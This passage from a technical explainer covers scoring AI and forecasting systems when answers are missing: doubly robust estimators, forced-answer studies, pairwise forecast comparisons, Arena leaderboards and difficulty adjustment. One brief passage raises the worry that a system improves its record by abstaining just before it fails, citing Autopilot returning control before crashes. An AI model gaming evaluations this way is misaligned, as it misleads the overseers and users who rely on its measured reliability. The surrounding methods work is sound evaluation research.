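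A classifier that abstains when it is unsure can still meet this condition, because X is the whole input, not a category such as "hard". The classifier receives the image but not its correct label, so for a given image, whether it abstains can't depend on whether its prediction is right. Choe and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data.

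The other condition, positivity, requires the classifier to answer every input with a probability of at least some fixed ε > 0. If it always abstains on X-rays of children, for example, the data contain no information about how it would do on them, and its predictions there could be arbitrarily bad.

The counterfactual score is the wrong target for an evaluator who wants to reward good judgement about when to abstain. Choe and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that are perfect on half of the inputs and abstain on 80% of the other half. If they always answered, the first would be right on 80% of that other half and the second on 60%. The first has the higher counterfactual score, 0.9 against 0.8. An older measure by Condessa and colleagues, which gives credit for withholding wrong answers, ranks the second higher, 0.72 against 0.66. The counterfactual score suits an evaluator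 who may later need the withheld predictions, such as a hospital whose human radiologist is also unsure about a scan.

### The doubly robust estimator

If both conditions hold, an evaluator can estimate ψ from the inputs, the abstentions and the scores that are visible. Choe and colleagues use this formula:

ψ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ μ̂(X) + (1 − R) / (1 − π̂(X)) × (S − μ̂(X)) ]

The sum runs over the n test items. Each term in it has a simple job:

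- μ̂(X) is a predicted score for the item. It comes from a statistical model that the evaluator fits to the answered items, and it fills in every cell, blank or not.
- S − μ̂(X) is the error of that prediction, which the evaluator can see only when the system answered.
- 1 − R removes the error term for blanks, where S is unknown.
- π̂(X) is the estimated probability that the system abstains on such an item. Dividing by 1 − π̂(X) makes each answered item stand in for similar items that the system skipped.

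With difficulty as the only feature, the formula gives the same 63% for B as reweighting. Its advantage appears when one of the two models is wrong. Suppose the score model predicts that B gets 50% of hard items right. Filling every cell with predictions gives 51% + 20% = 71%, which is too high. But B got three of its ten hard answers right, where the model predicted five. Since B answered only a quarter of the hard items, each answer counts four times, so the shortfall of two becomes eight. Over 100 items, that lowers the estimate by eight points, to 63%.

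If the score model is right, at 30%, and the abstention model is wrong, the total score on the ten hard answers still matches the prediction. The correction is therefore zero whatever weight those answers get, and the estimate is again 63%. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. It fails if both are wrong. With a predicted score of 50% and an abstention probability of 50% on hard items, for example, the estimate is 67%.

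In practice neither model is exactly right. Choe and colleagues require the product of the two models' errors to shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of test items, n, grows. They also fit both models on one part of the data and apply them to another, rotating the parts so that no item influences its own prediction.

### How well it works

Choe and colleagues first tested the estimator on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. Two classifiers labelled 2,000 random points in a square, and each abstained near its own decision boundary. Their true counterfactual scores were 0.86 and 0.74, but their selective scores were 0.86 and 0.81, so selective accuracy understated the gap by more than half. Choe and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times and built a 95% confidence interval for the gap each time. A valid method should miss the true gap about 5% of the time.

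| Method | Missed, random forest | Width | Missed, combined learner | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score model only | 64% | 0.02 | 91% | 0.01 |
| Abstention weights only | 14% | 0.13 | 3% | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 0.07 | 5% | 0.06 |

The columns show which method estimated the scores and abstention probabilities, either a random forest or a combination of several methods. Using the score model alone gave narrow intervals around the wrong value. Using the weights alone gave valid intervals with the combined methods, but they were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. When simple linear models replaced the flexible ones, the doubly robust interval missed the true value in every run, because neither the scores nor the abstentions followed a linear pattern.

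They then compared image classifiers on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories. They had the hidden predictions, so they could check the answers, which use the version of the Brier score where higher is better.

| Comparison | True gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same predictions, two fixed confidence thresholds | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same predictions, two random abstention rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
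| Different predictions, same random abstention rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals lead to the right conclusion about whether a gap exists, though in the last comparison the true value lies almost at the end of the interval. The result for fixed thresholds was partly luck. With a fixed threshold, the classifier always abstains on some images, so positivity fails and the method has no guarantee. Choe and colleagues explain that it worked because the two versions abstained on similar images and had similar scores on those images (0.604 and 0.576). The method might have done worse with two classifiers that abstained on different kinds of images.

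### Language models and the two conditions

Language models can easily break the first condition, because developers train them on huge amounts of text that may include the test. If the three hard items that B got right were in its training data, we can infer little from its 30% about the 30 hard items it skipped. Choe and colleagues note that a contaminated test can't measure general ability under any scoring method. They suggest using data that the system's developer can't have had, such as a hospital's own patient records.

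Checking for overlap requires access to the training data. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open model families whose developers publish their data. He found that 86 of the test questions overlapped with data from the later stages of training. Excluding them didn't change the outcome of any of his main hypothesis tests, but he didn't check the much larger body of text from the first stage of training. Outside evaluators usually can't check data from any stage of a closed model's training.

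Independent test data may not be enough, because the proof by Choe and colleagues assumes that the input determines the hidden prediction. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may reason well on one attempt at a question and badly on the next, and abstain only after the bad attempt. Whether it abstains then depends on the score it would have received, even on the same question.

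Positivity is the harder condition to meet. Researchers often run models with randomness switched off, which makes every abstention certain. Even with randomness, abstentions tend to repeat. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, took questions on which three commercial models had abstained and asked each question three more times. The models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them, compared with the 8.2% expected if each attempt were an independent draw at the model's average abstention rate.

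Three attempts can't show that a model would never answer a question. A model that answers a question 20% of the time will still abstain on three attempts in a row about half the time. Rare answers are also a problem because the estimator gives them very large weights. If a model answers some kind of question once in 100 attempts, that one answer is weighted as 100. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which uses the doubly robust estimator where people have graded only some of the responses, notes that the estimator can be unstable when the chance of seeing a response is near zero.

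One remedy is to drop the kinds of items that a system almost never answers and estimate its score on the rest. The estimate no longer applies to the full set, the same limitation that a homogeneous sample has.

### Forcing an answer

If the evaluator controls the prompt and can make the model answer every question, the counterfactual score becomes an ordinary average. Several studies have compared the same models with and without permission to abstain, and their results also show how far off the other methods would have been.

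Kumaran and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on their four-option questions. Ling and colleagues did it with three lightweight commercial models on several tests, including 500 true-or-false logic problems from the FLD set. The models saw either the usual answer options or the same options plus "Unknown". The selective accuracy and bounds below for Ling and colleagues' models are calculated from their published percentages.

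| Model | Right, may abstain | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Bounds | Right, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (four options) | 30.0% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 30.0–86.6% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (true/false) | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92.0% | 53.0–95.4% | 78.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (true/false) | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.1% | 54.1–92.7% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (true/false) | 23.2% | 69.4% | 75.8% | 23.2–92.6% | 61.9% |

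The forced score always lies inside the bounds, but the bounds are 39 to 69 points wide. Selective accuracy overestimates the forced score in every row, by 5 to 14 points, as expected if the models skip the questions they are less likely to get right. Whole-set accuracy underestimates it by 22 to 39 points, which makes it a much worse estimate than selective accuracy. Whole-set accuracy also puts Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whereas DeepSeek is slightly ahead when both must answer. Both gaps are under two points on 500 questions, so they may be noise.

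Forced answers include lucky guesses. Ling and colleagues gave models two true-or-false tests, then repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, this time without the "Unknown" option. Across both tests, the models got about 66% of the repeated questions right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered and that the abstentions came largely from the prompt. This is only partly convincing, because guessing alone would give 50%. If a model either knew the answer or guessed at random, 66% would mean that it knew about a third of the answers it had withheld.

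For GPT-4o, the two rounds together imply that it would have got about 60% of its skipped questions right, compared with 69% of those it answered. One of the three wrong options was deliberately unrelated to the question, so guessing would probably have scored above 25%.

A forced answer may also differ from the one the model would otherwise have withheld. When Kumaran and colleagues allowed GPT-4o to abstain, its favourite among the four real options matched its forced choice in 82% of cases. The agreement was weaker on the questions it skipped, which are the ones that matter here.

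Moon found that answers that change between prompts can alter a conclusion. He tested how well the models chose which answers to withhold by comparing them with a rule that withheld the answers the models rated least likely to be correct. Judged by their forced answers, the models gave up about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than the rule did. With two other ways of handling the changed answers, the difference was about 1 and about 15.

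The reasoning that a model writes before it abstains can also suggest what answer it would have given. Ling and colleagues used a separate language model to extract the conclusion from this reasoning. When the tested models chose "Unknown", the extractor found the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and a wrong one in 37.4%. The extractor was unreliable, since it failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the texts even when the tested models had no "Unknown" option.

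Researchers can adjust how often an open model abstains without changing the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they suppressed the pattern and 7.0% when they strengthened it. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the model did a little worse on the newly answered questions but still got many of them right.

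The abstention rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Moon added one line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", and the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. With that line, one version of the open model OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions, although it got 32% of those 483 right when told never to abstain. Ling and colleagues replaced the answer option "Unknown" with irrelevant words such as "Triangular", and the models chose them almost as often. Their result also depended on the type of question. With four-option questions, adding "Unknown" barely changed accuracy, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time.

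Evaluators therefore can't treat the set of blanks as a fixed property of a model, because the same model may have very different coverage and selective accuracy when two laboratories use different prompts. Even deciding which cells are blank takes judgement. In Moon's tests without the extra line, 12.7% of replies stated an abstention in the first sentence, and the grading model classified a further 7.7% as abstentions based on the whole reply.

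Forcing an answer to every skipped question can be expensive, and a company may not allow it. As a compromise, Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require a vendor to reveal the withheld prediction in an agreed fraction of abstentions. They worry that a system can improve its record by abstaining just before it fails, and cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that found 16 incidents where the system handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

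Revealing a system's answers to a random sample of the questions it skipped meets the positivity condition by design, and the sample need not be large. Suppose a system skips 3,000 of 10,000 questions and the evaluator forces it to answer 300 of those, chosen at random. This estimates its accuracy on the skipped questions to within about 6 points either way. Because skipped questions make up only 30% of the test, this adds less than 2 points of uncertainty either way to the overall score, whereas the assumption-free bounds would be 30 points apart.

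## Comparing systems two at a time on shared questions

Comparing systems two at a time keeps more data than a homogeneous sample, because each comparison needs only the items both systems answered (their overlap). In the earlier example, adding system C left no item that all three systems had answered, but comparing A with B and A with C uses all 200 filled cells.

The evaluator then has many verdicts to combine, each from a different set of items. Twelve systems make 66 pairs.

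### Ratios of scores on the overlap

Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2020, when the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub was collecting weekly forecasts of deaths from dozens of research teams. Some teams joined late, skipped weeks or left out states. Bracher (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic COVID19 forecasts under partial missingness*, proposed comparing the teams' models in pairs because he thought a regression model would be harder to get right.

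He used the weighted interval score, which he and three colleagues had introduced in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. It grades forecasts given as ranges. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width of the range, plus 2/α times the outcome's distance from the range if it falls outside. Suppose a team gives an 80% range (α = 0.2) of 100 to 140 deaths. If 120 people die, the score is 40. If 150 die, it is 40 + 10 × 10 = 140. The weighted interval score combines the scores for several such ranges with the error of the median forecast, and lower is better.

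For each pair of models i and j, Bracher takes the ratio of their mean scores on the overlap:

r(i, j) = mean score of i on the overlap / mean score of j on the overlap

A ratio below 1 means that i did better. The relative skill of model i is the geometric mean of its ratios against all M models, including itself:

relative skill of i = [r(i, 1) × r(i, 2) × … × r(i, M)]^(1/M)

A geometric mean suits ratios because a model that is twice as good as one rival and half as good as another averages 1. Relative skill compares a model with the other models, so most later users divide it by the relative skill of a simple baseline. The Hub's baseline predicts that the coming weeks will look like the latest one. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, gives this rescaled version of relative skill as a standard metric.

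Bracher included only models that covered at least half of the states and at least 12 of the 15 weeks from 18 May to 24 August 2020. He also removed forecasts of figures that health authorities later revised heavily. Under the 12-week rule, any two models share at least nine weeks, but five models might have no week in common.

In seven of the 15 weeks, at least one of the twelve qualifying models had no forecasts, so a homogeneous sample could have kept at most 329 of the 802 combinations of place and week that the baseline covered. Comparing only the baseline and the Hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, could have kept up to 647.

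The table gives each model's relative skill and two versions of its ratio to the baseline. The direct ratio uses only the questions that both the model and the baseline answered. The implied ratio is the model's relative skill divided by the baseline's.

| Model | Relative skill | Direct ratio to baseline | Implied ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| YYG-ParamSearch | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
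| UMass-MechBayes | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| LANL-GrowthRate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| IHME-CurveFit | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Baseline | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| UT-Mobility | 1.56 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| USACE-ERDC_SEIR | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.63 |

If every model had made every forecast, the last two columns would be identical, because each ratio would be one model's fixed average divided by another's. Bracher compares the columns to see how much the missing forecasts matter. For most of the 66 pairs, the direct and implied ratios agree to within 10%, and the largest differences are about 15%. He concludes that the comparisons are "almost transitive". One exception is GT-DeepCOVID, which covered fewer places than any other model. It was 12% better than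 the baseline by the implied ratio but 1% worse on the forecasts both had made.

To test whether a gap between two models could be due to chance, Bracher repeatedly recomputes the ratio after randomly swapping or keeping the two models' scores for each forecast date. The p-value is the share of these shuffled ratios that are more extreme than the real one. He swaps all of a date's scores together because forecasts made on the same day for different states and numbers of weeks ahead tend to have related errors. Treating them as separate evidence would make small gaps look significant.

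The ensemble was significantly better than every other model (p = 0.01 against the runner-up and below 0.01 against the rest). The four models ranked between the top three and the baseline did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.25 to 0.91), and only one of them was significantly better than the baseline at the 5% level. With 66 pairs, about three would be significant at that level by chance even if all the models were equally good.

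### Verdicts that form a cycle

Bracher's direct ratios contain a cycle. GT-DeepCOVID beat UCLA-SuEIR by 3%, UCLA-SuEIR beat the baseline by 14%, and the baseline beat GT-DeepCOVID by 1%. No ranking of the three agrees with all three results. The first and last of these gaps are small enough to be noise, but cycles can also arise without any noise. Suppose that three systems each take two of three 20-question tests:

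| | History | Maths | Law | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 14 | blank | 10 | 60% |
| System Y | 10 | 14 | blank | 60% |
| System Z | blank | 10 | 14 | 60% |

X beats Y on history, Y beats Z on maths, and Z beats X on law, each time by 14 to 10. No question was answered by all three systems, so the homogeneous sample is empty. X's ratios are 14/10 against Y and 10/14 against Z, which multiply to 1, so X has a relative skill of 1. The same holds for Y and Z.

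Each verdict is correct for the 20 questions it covers, but the tie may still be wrong for all 60. Suppose X would have got 16 of the maths questions right, Y 8 of the law questions and Z 8 of the history questions. X would then have won on the full set, with 40 right answers to 32 each for Y and Z, despite losing to Z on the only questions they both answered.

The geometric mean always produces a ranking, even when the pairwise results contradict each other, so an evaluator who publishes only the final column hides any cycle. The ranking can also reverse a direct comparison. JHU_IDD-CovidSP did 5% worse than UT-Mobility on the forecasts both had made, but it has the better relative skill because of its ratios against the other models. A third model's missing forecasts can therefore affect the order of two others.

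Applying the method to a benchmark also means choosing whether to compare accuracies or error rates. If two systems get 98% and 99% right, the ratio of their accuracies is about 1.01, but the first makes twice as many errors as the second. Error rates are closer to what the epidemiologists used, since their score is a penalty, but the ratio is zero or undefined if either system makes no errors on the questions they share.

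### The assumption about gaps, and later practice

Bracher calls his main assumption "non-informative missingness". It means that one model's advantage over another is about the same on the forecasts that one of them skipped as on those both made. Because the method uses ratios of scores, it already allows for weeks that are harder for everyone, as long as they raise both models' scores in proportion. But if a team withholds forecasts when its own model is struggling, the shared forecasts make that model look better than it is in every pair, so the method doesn't protect against selective abstention. With only two systems, the method is the same as a homogeneous sample, and it would produce the same misleading 17-point gap between the equally knowledgeable P and Q.

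The clearest case of a worrying gap comes from the Hub's forecasts of infections. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts over 73 weeks, using relative scores scaled to the baseline. A model called LNQ-ens1 beat all the others on most measures. It had submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave, but it qualified because the rules required forecasts for only half of the weeks. Forecasts in general did worst when infections were rising, and the last third of the period included the rise of both Delta and Omicron. LNQ-ens1 may have been the best model anyway, but its relative scores provide no evidence of how well it would have forecast those waves.

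Lopez and colleagues also note that relative scores don't allow formal inference about differences between teams. To study how skill changed over time, they fitted a separate regression for each team, with terms for the phase of the epidemic and the number of cases. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, used the pairwise method for 29 models in 32 countries. The ensemble's median score relative to the baseline was 0.71, compared with 1.04 for the individual models. They did not test the differences because they considered it unclear how best to do so across many models. They also warn that the choice of baseline affects the scores.

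The method is still in use. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, built thousands of alternative ensembles from the European forecasts. The ensembles were available on different dates, and scores tend to be low when there are few infections, so a plain average would have favoured ensembles that happened to cover quiet weeks. They used overlap ratios to avoid this and required each ensemble to be available for at least half of the period. In a second experiment every ensemble covered every date, so they divided one average by another. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) applies the same ratios to Brier scores for estimates of how common each virus variant is.

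The term "relative weighted interval score" sometimes refers to a different calculation. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, a study of influenza, it means the score relative to a single reference ensemble, with no averaging over pairs. Some researchers avoid pairwise comparison. *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation* (2023) drops any forecast that one of the compared models missed, as the Hurricane Center does. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) mentions filling the gaps or giving them a default score as ways to keep more of the Hub's models in a comparison.

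### Leaderboards with whole benchmarks missing

Many leaderboards average a system's results over several benchmarks, and sometimes a system has no result on one of them. Ratios are awkward here because the benchmarks may use different kinds of score. In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) point out that a comparison can mix translation quality with speed or the number of parameters, and that some of these measures have no upper limit. They replace the scores with rankings.

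Their method has three steps:

1. On each benchmark, rank the systems that have a score. This is a partial ranking, since it leaves some systems out.
2. List every complete ranking that keeps those systems in the same order, with the missing ones inserted anywhere. For each pair of systems, record the share of these rankings in which the first is ahead of the second.
3. Add up the shares over all the benchmarks. For each system this gives the expected number of rivals ahead of it, and the system with the lowest total wins.

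Adding up positions in this way is the Borda count, an old voting rule. Suppose X beats Y on a benchmark and Z has no score. Three rankings fit this result, with Z first, second or third. Averaged over these rankings, X's position is 1⅓, Z's is 2 and Y's is 2⅔. In the cyclic example above, every system gets each of these average positions once, so this method also produces a three-way tie.

If 10 of 20 systems are missing scores, about 670 billion rankings are compatible with the known scores. Himmi and colleagues derive a formula for each pair's share, which avoids listing them all. If n of the N systems have a score, the one ranked r among them has an average position of r(N + 1)/(n + 1), and each missing system has an average position of (N + 1)/2, the middle of the field.

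The method's weak point is how it treats missing systems. In a field of 20, a blank counts as place 10.5, whatever the system's results on other benchmarks. A system that would have come last gains almost ten places by not taking the test, and one that would have come first loses as many. Suppose system A comes first of 20 on nine benchmarks and has no score on the tenth, while system B comes second on those nine and first on the tenth. Their totals are 9 + 10.5 = 19.5 and 18 + 1.05 = 19.05, so B wins overall, although A would win a pairwise comparison by nine benchmarks to none.

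Himmi and colleagues tested the method on results from four collections of language benchmarks: GLUE, SuperGLUE, XTREME and GEM. They deleted scores at random and measured how closely the ranking from the remaining scores matched the one from the full data, using a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) that is 1 for identical orders. Their method's correlation was more than 10 points higher than that of the usual approach, which averages the available scores. The advantage was largest when 5% to 40% of the scores were missing.

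The correlation between the two methods' rankings was only 0.17 to 0.36, and the same system came first under both in 52% of cases on GEM, 20% on SuperGLUE, 19% on XTREME and 10% on GLUE. Which system tops a leaderboard could therefore easily depend on which method is used.

These experiments measure stability, since the deletions were random and each method was compared with its own ranking from the full data. They don't test the harder case, in which a developer leaves out the benchmarks where its system does badly. Himmi and colleagues also derive a confidence interval for each pair, whose width depends on how many times the two systems have been compared. By their formula, a system would have to win about 62 of 100 comparisons for an evaluator to be 95% confident that it is better.

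Since then, ranking has often been used alongside averaging. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports both average accuracy and average rank. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) uses the Kemeny–Young method, which looks for the order that disagrees least with the individual rankings. The method extends easily to missing benchmarks, because each pair of systems can be compared using only the benchmarks that have scores for both. This would put the first system ahead in the nine-benchmark example. Neither paper uses the compatible rankings of Himmi and colleagues.

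### Voting leaderboards

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. By May 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025), the organisation that ran it. In the response matrix, each prompt is an item that only two systems answered, and most pairs of systems may never be compared directly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that by September 2024 users had compared 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models.

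A raw win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength π and assumes that

probability that i beats j = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

The odds multiply along a chain, much like Bracher's ratios. If i beats j in 60% of votes and j beats k in 60%, the odds are 1.5 each time, so the odds of i beating k are 2.25, a 69% chance, even if the two never meet. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, describes the fit as a logistic regression. Each vote has a +1 for the model shown first and a −1 for the model shown second, and the regression finds the strengths that best predict the winners. To handle ties, SciArena duplicates all the votes and counts half of the tied ones for each side.

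The fit needs a connected network of comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites Ford's 1957 proof that the strengths have finite estimates only if, however the models are split into two groups, a model in each group has beaten a model in the other at least once. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a check, done before fitting, that a chain of comparisons links all the models.

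Arena doesn't sample its models evenly. Singh and colleagues found that from January to March 2025, the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while those from Reka, a smaller company, reached at most 3.3%. They also found that Arena had cut the sampling of 205 of its 243 public models to almost zero, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

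Uneven sampling alone doesn't necessarily bias the estimated strengths. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, point out that Arena chooses its pairings based on votes it has already seen, so the fit remains valid. In Rubin's terms, the missing votes are missing at random. A model with few votes has a less certain score. This argument assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that one strength per model is enough for all kinds of prompts.

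Singh and colleagues simulated leaderboards on which models didn't all face the same tasks or opponents. In one simulation, four models competed on a mix of two kinds of task, and the mix shifted from the first kind to the second halfway through. One model, D, was much better than B on the second kind and much worse on the first. Retiring D before the shift produced a completely different final order of the four models from keeping D throughout. In another simulation, with seven models and 2,000 votes, the ranking was correct when every pair could meet, but four models were out of order when only some pairs could. Arena's actual prompts have also changed over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

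Tests on real votes are more reassuring. Bakshi and colleagues ran much the same check as Bracher on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For each pair with at least three opponents in common, they compared the direct result with the one implied by those opponents. If the statistical model holds, the slope of direct on implied log-odds is 1. It was 0.99 for unrelated models but 1.28 for versions of the same model. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order. Because the votes end in August 2024, they can't show whether later retirements distorted the ranking.

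Choosing which results to publish biases scores more directly. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and release only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The withheld scores were lower, so the published ones are too high on average. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

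Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, and that any company could submit as many versions as it had capacity to test. The intervals do overlap, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a company that submits many versions and keeps the highest score benefits from noise in the scores.

Some newer leaderboards correct for uneven sampling when they estimate each system's strength. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people vote on browser games built by AI agents, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its matchup came up. If one pairing was ten times as likely as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. This stops the most frequent pairings from dominating the fit when a single strength per system is too simple to describe the votes. Weighting adds no votes for pairings that the leaderboard never offered, so estimates for those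 still depend entirely on indirect comparisons through other opponents.

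## Adjusting for difficulty when systems share few or no questions

In the worked example, systems B and C have no items in common, but both share items with system A, and an evaluator can use A's answers to judge how hard each item is. Correcting every score for item difficulty, which is called difficulty adjustment, then puts B and C on one scale. The same method can compare other systems that share no items, such as a model from 2024 and one from last week.

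Every version of the correction assumes that a system's advantage over other systems does not depend on which items it drew. The best-known result from ForecastBench, a public test of how well AI systems predict real events, relies on this assumption. In July 2026 ForecastBench's operators reported that AI had probably caught up with some of the best human forecasters, who had last answered the test's questions two years earlier.

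### The two-way model

The simplest version treats each score as a sum:

score = system effect + item effect + noise

The model gives each system a constant effect across items and each item a constant effect across systems. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects model because each row and column of the response matrix gets its own constant. The evaluator finds the constants that minimise the sum of the squared noise terms over the filled cells only.

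Suppose a benchmark has two pools of questions. System X took only pool 1, system Y took only pool 2, and system Z took both.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 70% | blank | 70% | 60% |
| System Y | blank | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| System Z | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

X's raw score is 15 points higher than Y's. But Z scored 20 points lower on pool 2 than on pool 1, which suggests that pool 2 is 20 points harder. X beat Z by 10 points on pool 1, and Y beat Z by 15 points on pool 2, so the model puts Y 5 points ahead of X. It predicts that X would have scored 50% on pool 2 and that Y would have scored 75% on pool 1. Each adjusted score in the table is a system's average over both pools.

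As a shortcut, some evaluators subtract each question's average score from every system's score on it. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, does this with Brier scores to remove the effect of which questions each system answered. In the example, the average is 65% on pool 1 and 47.5% on pool 2, so X is 5 points above average and Y is 7.5 points above. This halves Y's lead to 2.5 points.

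The shortcut can also reverse the ranking, because a question's average depends on which systems answered it. If a very strong system answered pool 2 and scored 90%, the pool's average would rise to 61.7%. Y would then be 6.7 points below average, and X would appear better. The two-way model avoids this error because it estimates the new system's strength separately, so Y's lead over X stays at 5 points.

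### Why the systems must form a chain

Without Z, we could not tell from the data whether X or Y is better. Y might be stronger and pool 2 much harder than pool 1, or X might be stronger and the pools equally hard. Both explanations fit the two remaining scores perfectly.

To compare all the systems, every pair must generally be linked by a chain of shared items. If the systems split into two groups that share no items, an evaluator can add 10 points to every system effect in one group and subtract 10 from the effect of every item that group answered. All the predicted scores stay the same, so the data can't determine which group is stronger.

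A linking system is only useful if its ability stays the same across both pools. If the questions are about current events, and Z answered pool 1 in 2024 and pool 2 in 2026, Z would score lower on pool 2 partly because its knowledge was out of date. The statistical model would then overestimate the difficulty of pool 2, and therefore Y's ability.

Each link also adds sampling error, and Y's 5-point lead depends on four percentages. With 100 questions in each pool, and if the systems' mistakes are unrelated, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way. The evaluator would need about 1,440 questions per pool to reduce it to 5 points. In practice the margin would be somewhat smaller, since two systems that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong.

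With only two systems and a separate effect for every item, the two-way model gives the same result as a homogeneous sample. An item that only one system answered provides no information about the difference between the two systems, because the item's effect can be set to match whatever that system scored. The model therefore has the same weakness as a homogeneous sample when a system skips the items that it in particular would fail.

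### An advantage on which scale?

The assumption that a system's advantage is the same on all items is ambiguous, because an advantage can be a difference or a ratio. The two-way model uses differences in percentage points, which puts Y ahead. An evaluator could instead compare ratios of error rates, as Bracher did with penalties in epidemic forecasts. X made errors on 30% of pool 1 and Z on 40%, so X's error rate was a quarter lower. Y made errors on 45% of pool 2 and Z on 60%, which is also a quarter lower, so X and Y are tied by this measure.

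Each answer is correct if its assumption holds, but the scores in the table can't show which assumption is right. To test the assumptions, X would have to answer some questions from pool 2, or Y some from pool 1. If X took 100 questions from pool 2, the two-way model predicts about 50 right answers and the error-ratio method predicts 55. Telling these predictions apart would take a much larger sample, but 100 questions would be enough to show that both were far off, for example if X got 30 or 70 right.

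### Item response theory

Percentage points have an obvious defect as a scale, since the two-way model can predict scores above 100%. A system that beats Z by 15 points would be predicted to score 110% on a pool where Z scores 95%. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who took different sets of test questions, avoids this by modelling the probability of a correct answer:

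probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weak systems from strong ones. When θ equals b, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. With a = 1, the probability rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% when it is two units above. With a = 2, it reaches 88% at one unit above.

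If every item has the same discrimination, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with an item as one of the opponents. A system "beats" an item by answering it correctly, and the ratio of two systems' odds of doing so is the same for every item. In the example, X's odds of a correct answer are 1.56 times Z's, and Y's are 1.83 times Z's. If the questions within each pool are equally hard, the model predicts that X would score 51% on pool 2 and Y would score 73% on pool 1, so Y would lead by about 4 points over both pools.

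Differences in discrimination can reverse this order. Suppose the questions in pool 2 separate systems twice as sharply as those in pool 1. Y's lead over Z on pool 2 would then reflect a smaller difference in ability (0.30 units) than X's lead over Z on pool 1 (0.44 units), so X would be the better system. The evaluator can't detect this from Z's two scores, because estimating discrimination requires several systems of different ability that answered both pools.

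*An IRT forecasting model* applies item response theory to people who forecast events. A person's mean Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast, so the paper jointly estimates each person's expertise and each event's difficulty and discrimination.

### Joining whole benchmarks

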